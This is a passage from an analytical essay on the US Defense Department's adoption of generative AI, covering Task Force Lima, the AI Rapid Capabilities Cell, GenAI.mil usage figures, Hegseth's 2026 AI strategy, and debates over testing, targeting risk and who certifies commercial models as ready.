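| Follow and adopt new models and test methods | Operational Test and Evaluation |
| Help write security standards that small firms can afford to meet | Chief Information Officer; acquisition, policy and intelligence offices |
| Study classification problems and expand secure chatbots for staff | Chief Information Officer; intelligence office |
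| Write and fund a strategy for acquiring generative AI | Defense Innovation Unit; Chief Information Officer |
| Make guidelines and policies consistent | Policy office |
| Speed up ATOs, perhaps with generative AI, and make them valid across DoD | Chief Information Officer |
| Share knowledge and reward responsible pilots | Military departments |

The task force described this as a "federation" of the work across responsible offices, but the CDAO has primary responsibility for all eight tasks. The other offices only assist, even when the task is to reform their own rules. The Chief Information Officer, for example, oversees network security but does not lead the work on ATOs. This arrangement was optimistic, since the two offices had disagreed that year about who was responsible for some digital infrastructure.

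The published summary gives no pilot results, error rates or costs. It reports that pilots met "substantial challenges", but not how many failed or whether any saved time. Plumb said that the task force had submitted a detailed report and that DoD was releasing its executive summary, according to AFCEA's *DoD Folds Task Force Lima Into a More Permanent AI Cell*. In July 2026 the CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* page still offered only the summary. Secrecy is easier to justify for a pilot on intelligence data than for one that helped with payroll or procurement forms.

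### The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell

Plumb closed the task force and announced its successor, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, on 11 December 2024. She said the group had done so much in 12 months that it did not need the full 18. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches new generative AI ‘cell’ with $100M for pilots, experiments* (2024) notes that the original schedule would have run into early 2025, after Biden's appointees had left. By finishing early, those appointees could choose the successor and commit its first money themselves.

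The CDAO ran the cell with the Defense Innovation Unit, DoD's office for working with commercial technology companies. They took over the task force's list of uses, which by then covered hundreds of tasks in 15 areas. Eight of the areas are military, among them operational planning, intelligence and cyber operations, and seven are administrative, such as finance, health records and legal analysis. The cell would try out a tool quickly, assess whether it worked and whether people used it, and then, if the results justified it, buy it for wider use. The initial budget was $100 million from research funds for fiscal years 2024 and 2025:

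- $40 million in grants for small and non-traditional companies;
- $35 million for four pilots of frontier models, meaning the most advanced available, with two for military operations and two for office work;
- $20 million for computing power and "sandboxes", separate environments for safe testing, one each with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle;
- $5 million for trials with users, including in the CDAO's regular Global Information Dominance Experiments, where combatant commands try out new tools.

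The pilots were to run in 90-day periods, and Plumb declined to say when any tool would be ready for general use. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell*, she called the approach "better brakes make faster trains". DoD would test a model, fix its faults and repeat until it was reliable enough for the job at hand. This was Hicks's position on AI in general and closely followed the task force's first recommendation. The CDAO also published a version of its Responsible AI Toolkit for generative AI, which contributed to the work on guidelines. The CDAO's page on the cell lists the 15 areas but gives no results from the four pilots.

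### From experiments to GenAI.mil

The task force had wanted DoD to expand two secure experimental chatbots, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, so that curious staff would not paste sensitive material into public ones. The Air Force ran NIPRGPT, named after DoD's main unclassified network, and the Army ran CamoGPT. Even an experimental chatbot needed extensive security work. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) lists many federal and military standards that independent assessors had used to check the system.

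These tools reached a small part of DoD. James Mazol, a senior research and engineering official, recalled that about 80,000 people were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began, mostly on what he called "homebrew, bespoke models". Emil Michael, DoD's chief technology officer, gave the same figure for December 2025, almost a year later, so the number is probably a rough estimate.

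On 14 July 2025, under the new administration, the CDAO (2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. In total, DoD could spend up to $800 million, eight times the cell's first budget. With these contracts, DoD carried out the recommendation to use commercial models and talent, but critics questioned how it had tested the models. The contracts also fell short of the acquisition strategy that the task force had asked for, which was to cover testing, upkeep and computing as well as purchase.

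In December 2025, DoD launched GenAI.mil, a single website that offers commercial models to its roughly three million service members, civilians and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first available. According to Lawfare, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all staff to make AI part of their "battle rhythm every single day", and DoD cleared the service for controlled unclassified information. Staff could now give a chatbot ordinary internal documents that the 2023 rules had kept out of public chatbots. GenAI.mil did more than any other measure to carry out the recommendation to provide a secure alternative, though it used commercial models rather than the military's own. A shared platform also comes close to what the task force wanted from ATOs, because components don't each have to approve the same model.

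User education, another recommendation, got off to a poor start. On the first morning, a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on government computers, and a senior Army official told DefenseScoop that colleagues had wondered whether it was a hack. The CDAO later set up a GenAI.mil Task Force to help units use the tools in their routine work. Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, names the 82nd Airborne Division among the first to receive help.

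Security approval remained slow. The Department of War announced its partnership with OpenAI in February 2026, in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, but ChatGPT did not reach the platform until 31 August, the same day as xAI's Grok. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) attributes the approval to "months of security testing".

Anthropic's model, Claude, never joined the portal. Anthropic wanted the contract to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while DoD insisted on being allowed to use the model for any purpose it considered lawful. DoD then declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a designation that a federal judge ruled illegal in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The task force had recommended making sure that DoD could license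 frontier models, but its summary does not discuss what to do if a supplier objects to how DoD wants to use one.

Usage grew quickly, but officials' figures conflict. GenAI.mil passed one million users within two months. In June 2026 Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop (2026). On 22 September Mazol said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about 500,000 used generative AI nearly every day, according to Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*. Michael's figure was therefore almost certainly a count of everyone who had ever tried it. Two days after Mazol's statement, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the latest and highest figure. The users in one week cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform, so either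 Mazol's total was out of date or the officials were counting different things.

By any of these counts, DoD has adopted generative AI far more widely than it had when the task force closed. The counts don't measure how often the answers are wrong, and neither does the CDAO's claim that staff have cut many tasks from months to days.

The shortage of computing power has continued since the task force ended. Mazol plans to put frontier models on DoD's secret and top secret networks, which will need their own secure computing capacity. Cameron Stanley, the Chief Digital and AI Officer, told the same conference in September 2026 that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". He wants staff to use models no larger than the job requires, so each answer costs less to produce.

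## Hicks on hype and risk, and the cases for more speed or more caution

The officials who launched GenAI.mil thought the Pentagon had been too slow to use AI, while other critics thought Hicks was already adopting it faster than the Pentagon could test it. Hicks's answer to both was that the Pentagon needed speed and safety together, since an unsafe system would not help it win.

### Hicks: speed and safety together

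In June 2023, two months before she set up Task Force Lima, Hicks published an op-ed called *What the Pentagon Thinks About Artificial Intelligence*. She pointed to a growing gap between American and Chinese safeguards for military AI, repeated the US commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and challenged China to do the same.

Three analysts replied to the op-ed in a collection by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank. Bill Drexel agreed about the gap and credited DoD with thinking about AI safety early. Michael Depp called the op-ed a "charm offensive" over less than 1% of the defence budget. He expected little from China and thought Hicks's real aim was to reassure America's partners. Josh Wallin wanted her to go further and let American and Chinese engineers exchange information about testing, which he thought would make both sides'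 weapons safer. China did move on one point in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

At the November 2023 briefing, Hicks argued that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems" (Klare 2023, *Pentagon Struggles to Exploit Advances in AI*). She also said that the US was not seeking an AI arms race with China (Wang, *Pentagon unveils AI strategy to boost US ‘decision advantage’ in China competition*). On weapons, she said, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force," in remarks reprinted by War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal. DoD had updated Directive 3000.09, its rule on autonomous weapons, in January 2023. The directive does not cover cyber operations, where military leaders increasingly wanted autonomy (Robertson and Demarest 2023, *Pentagon debuts new data and AI strategy after Biden’s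 executive order*).

Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, thought the strategy overwhelmingly favoured speed rather than balancing the two aims, and that it reflected an arms-race mindset. He also worried that letting each command choose its own AI software would weaken central control over safety. He said senior officials admitted this, but as proof he quoted Hicks's judgement that most commercial LLMs were immature, which concerns the products rather than who buys them. On decentralisation, Martell said components could build AI however they liked if they followed DoD's required "patterns of behavior". That only works if somebody checks, and GAO later found that some components did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems.

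Hicks kept to the same position in 2024. In February she told technology and defence executives, "We don't have the luxury of choosing one or the other," referring to speed and safety (Inside Defense). In March she credited America's lead in AI to a free society committed to responsible use, but also urged DoD to modernise quickly because Beijing was deploying more AI (Nextgov, *Pentagon official says US values will outcompete Beijing in AI*, 2024). That is hard to reconcile with her denial of an arms race, since she was setting DoD's pace by China's. At a forum on Responsible AI in October, she argued that AI is useful only where people trust it and it deserves their trust (Olay, *Deputy Defense Secretary highlights DOD's commitment to responsible AI use*, 2024).

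Her claim about values is weaker than her claim about trust, which can at least be tested. The effect of values is hard to separate from that of other likely causes of the American lead, such as private investment and advanced chips.

### What Hicks and Martell said about hype

Hicks was restrained about hype. She came closest to a warning in the November 2023 judgement on commercial LLMs, but softened it by adding that people already used some of DoD's own models in their regular work.

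Martell was much blunter. "I'm scared to death," he said of generative AI at a Baltimore conference in May 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) reported his explanation that chatbots do not understand context but write with such authority that people believe them, which would make them a "perfect tool" for disinformation. On 11 August, the day after Hicks signed the memorandum creating Task Force Lima, Martell spoke at DEF CON, a large hacker convention. According to a summary by OODA Loop, he said that LLMs are not sentient and cannot reason, and asked developers for more rigour to limit hallucinations.

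The Decoder's article *Top Pentagon official warns against use of generative AI in military* describes a warning against using LLMs without effective ways to validate them, though its headline suggests a call for a ban. The warning fits the task force he was about to oversee. His claim that LLMs cannot reason looks weaker now than it did then, but his demand for validation does not depend on it.

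Since leaving office, Hicks has concentrated on how quickly DoD can get equipment into service. She is a senior fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center and, as Hicks (2026) discloses, also a company director and adviser in the private sector. Her main Belfer publication, *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman), is an insiders' history of Replicator, her drone programme, with lessons on incentives, feedback and iteration. The title's emphasis on speed and scale also fits her successors' strategy.

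### Hegseth: speed first

Calls for more speed began well before 2026. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief, argued in Flournoy (2023) that DoD had to "accelerate—not slow" its adoption of responsible AI or risk losing its military superiority. She agreed with Hicks on safety and wanted a very high bar wherever force was involved. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, was harsher. Its *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition* describes the Pentagon as a "distant observer" of advanced AI, often more concerned with risks than opportunities. It warns that by 2030 the US military could be only the fourth most powerful entity in America, behind three AI companies.

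Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took up the case for more speed in January 2026. He signed three memoranda on 9 January and gave a speech about them on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). "Speed wins; speed dominates," he said in the speech, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

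The main memorandum, the Department of War (2026) *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, runs to six pages. Hegseth wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being how closely an AI's behaviour matches what people intend. He gave no estimate of either risk. Where Hicks had named no lead projects, he named seven:

| Area | Project | Purpose |
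|---|---|---|
| Warfighting | Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Warfighting | Agent Network | AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, help with everything from campaign planning to strikes |
| Warfighting | Ender's Foundry | Better AI simulations |
| Intelligence | Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
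| Intelligence | Project Grant | Make deterrence more active and its results easier to interpret |
| Office work | GenAI.mil | Give all staff commercial AI models |
| Office work | Enterprise Agents | Methods for building and using AI agents in administration |

Each project has a single leader and reports monthly, and each had six months to give its first demonstration. Every service, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to choose three projects of its own to follow these first ones.

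Most of the seven projects are ways of finding or spreading useful AI, so Hegseth did not really bet on winning weapons either. The bigger change is the order of work. Hicks's pyramid put good data at the bottom and AI on top, while Hegseth expects work on data, computing and staff to follow as the projects run into shortages. This gives officials an obvious first thing to fund, which the 2023 strategy lacked, but a project with a monthly deadline may patch only the data it needs.

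Hegseth kept more of Hicks's approach than his language suggests. Like Hicks, he wanted quick field trials with constant user feedback, and he ordered components to deliver the data catalogues that her May 2021 memorandum had required. Anyone who refuses the CDAO's request for data must now justify the refusal within seven days.

Hegseth treats testing differently. He listed "test and evaluation and certification", along with security approvals and contracting rules, among the "blockers" that DoD must eliminate where they inhibit fast fielding. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in statute. The five ethical principles and Directive 3000.09 are department policy, so the board could presumably waive requirements based on them. Defense One (2026) also counted Responsible AI and ethics among the blockers, but Hegseth addressed them separately, in a passage headed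 "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

In that passage he added two conditions to Responsible AI. Models must have no "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, and no supplier's usage policy may limit lawful military applications. He gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity, and the acquisition office 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. The five principles were mostly duties for DoD, such as testing its systems and being able to switch them off, whereas the new conditions are mostly demands on suppliers.

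Hegseth did not formally replace the 2023 strategy. He never mentioned it or the five principles, but he told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum. In October 2026 GAO still described the 2023 strategy as giving directions to components. It also still defined Responsible AI by the ethical principles and called Hegseth's passage a clarification. Officials therefore have two definitions of Responsible AI, and where they conflict, the newer one very probably takes precedence.

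Hegseth's critics objected most to who would hold power. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, argue that the initiative changes who has authority over decisions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it "reckless" for DoD to demand that Anthropic drop its limits on use, because the demand assumes that AI can be trusted to target and kill. The case for Hegseth's clause is that an elected government, answerable to courts and Congress, should decide how its army fights. That is a reasonable view about authority, but it does not show that the model works.

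### Khlaaf: defence standards for commercial models

Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, and a former safety engineer at OpenAI. She starts from how engineers approve other dangerous machines, a practice that *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) traces to Cold War studies of nuclear systems. A society decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers measure safety-critical and defence systems against that threshold. In civil aviation, for example, designers aim to keep catastrophic failures below about one in a billion flight hours. Governments have agreed on no similar threshold for AI. In the AI Now Institute's summary of the paper, Khlaaf objects that vague claims are displacing proven evaluation methods.

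She applied this standard to DoD's July 2025 contracts with four AI companies. She told DefenseScoop that, based on public information, the companies' models would probably not meet the usual thresholds for critical military settings. Proper testing normally takes much longer than the contracts seemed to allow. DoD had also recently halved the office of its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions.

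*Mind the Gap* (2024), which Khlaaf wrote with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, describes two more dangers that an accuracy test would miss. Developers train commercial models partly on personal data, which could end up in surveillance and target lists. The models also give opponents new ways to attack any military system connected to them.

Martell shared some of this distrust of suppliers. In March 2024, weeks before he left, he told a congressional hearing that he was frustrated with technology companies that present AI as the solution to existential problems or the cause of them, according to The Washington Times (2024).

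Flournoy and Hegseth would reply that delay also harms people if a better-equipped opponent wins. Khlaaf's argument is also about critical settings, so it has little force against using a chatbot to draft leave forms. Companies have greatly improved their models since she made her prediction. Yet DoD has published no results showing that any of these models meets a defence threshold, and in safety engineering the supplier has to prove that a system is safe. On the public evidence, her objection to using the models in targeting still stands.

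### Does assurance slow adoption?

Hicks's officials expected testing and ethical rules to speed up adoption, because soldiers would be less hesitant to use systems they trusted. The 2022 Pathway is based on this claim. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that Responsible AI should be "considered the same as operationally effective AI", which is close to what Hicks said in 2023. Hegseth, by contrast, assumed that much of the checking only caused delay.

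Some evidence supports Hegseth's view. Security testing delayed ChatGPT's arrival on GenAI.mil until more than six months after DoD announced it. The portal passed a million users while seven of the ten posts in the CDAO's Responsible AI Division were empty, so thin oversight did not deter users. But Hegseth had told them to use it, and officers willing to draft emails with a chatbot may still refuse to let it suggest targets.

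Both sides may be right, because testing lengthens the wait before a unit gets a tool but may shorten the time the unit then takes to rely on it. DoD could measure this by giving similar units the same tool, some with full test results and training and others with only basic instructions. It would record how soon each unit got the tool and began to use it, and how often its members accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones. If DoD tracked only usage, it would count a unit that trusts a faulty tool as a success. Hegseth has ordered metrics for deployment speed, usage and mission impact, but only mission impact might reveal this problem.

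### Can deployment find the risks when an error could kill?

Hegseth wants to speed up the 2023 strategy's cycle of release and correction, but rare errors take a long time to show up.

Suppose DoD will accept a targeting aid only if it makes a grave mistake less than once in 10,000 recommendations. Testers would need about 30,000 consecutive recommendations without such a mistake to be 95% confident that it meets this standard. A unit that handles 50 a day would need 600 days to collect that many. Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of public release. If the supplier replaced the model every three months, the unit would see about 4,500 recommendations from each version, and even a perfect record would only rule out error rates above roughly one in 1,500. Some evidence about one version carries over to the next, but it is hard to know how much.

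Hicks's safeguard was that a human is always responsible for the use of force. This helps if that person has the time and information to spot a bad recommendation. If a commander has two minutes and sees only the model's summary, making them responsible does little to prevent a mistake and mainly determines who is blamed for it.

DoD can gather evidence without risking lives by running a model alongside human analysts and acting only on the analysts' conclusions. Simulations can provide many more test cases, but only for situations their designers thought of. Both methods take time, which Hegseth wants to save.

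*Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, reports that LLMs helped to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, and argues that adoption has far outpaced testing for real-world risks. No public record shows how often the models were wrong there. A log of serious faults, noting whether testers or users found each one, would do much to settle the dispute, and DoD could give it to the Inspector General in classified form. If most of the grave faults turned up only in combat, continuous deployment would have revealed the risks, as the 2023 strategy promised, but people might have died in the process.

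### Who decides that a model is ready?

In November 2023, Hicks made DoD's judgment about whether commercial LLMs were ready. Hegseth has since reduced suppliers' say over how DoD uses their models, but he has also, probably without intending to, given them more say over when a model is ready. His 30-day deadline runs from the day a company releases a model to the public. The less time DoD has for its own tests, the more it relies on the company's decision that the model was fit to release.

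Companies do not make that decision with war in mind. Opinio Juris notes that AI laboratories set most of their own safety standards, and that the tests they must pass before a sale do not cover international law or military decisions. DoD has also hired them to forecast the risks of their own future models. According to the contracts, the companies have advanced methods for this, a claim Khlaaf called dubious in The Intercept's *AI giants work hand in hand with the Pentagon, contracts reveal*. The companies know things about their models that nobody else does, so DoD has good reason to ask them, but less reason to treat their answer as final.

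DoD's own testers also have a conflict of interest. The CDAO oversees Responsible AI, but Hegseth also judges it by how fast it deploys AI. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office's move under the research and engineering chief lets it work "much more quickly". In those remarks, he did not suggest that its testing had become stricter.

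As a compromise, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends in its *Response to the DOD RFI on Defense Industrial Base Adoption* that the CDAO, the research office and the operational test office jointly lead a team that sets testing standards for commercial models across DoD. Congress has moved in a similar direction. The defence bills for fiscal year 2026 provided for cross-functional teams to assess and oversee models, as Annett and Giordano describe. Courtney's guide for programme managers, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, discusses the binding requirements of that year's defence act alongside Hegseth's 30-day rule. Managers have to satisfy both, and Hegseth's board cannot waive the act because it is law.

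To find out who judges models best, DoD could have the supplier, the CDAO and an outside team each test the same model on the same military tasks and predict its failures. DoD would later check the predictions against what happened in use. Someone would still have to decide how many failures are acceptable for a given task, which testing can't settle.
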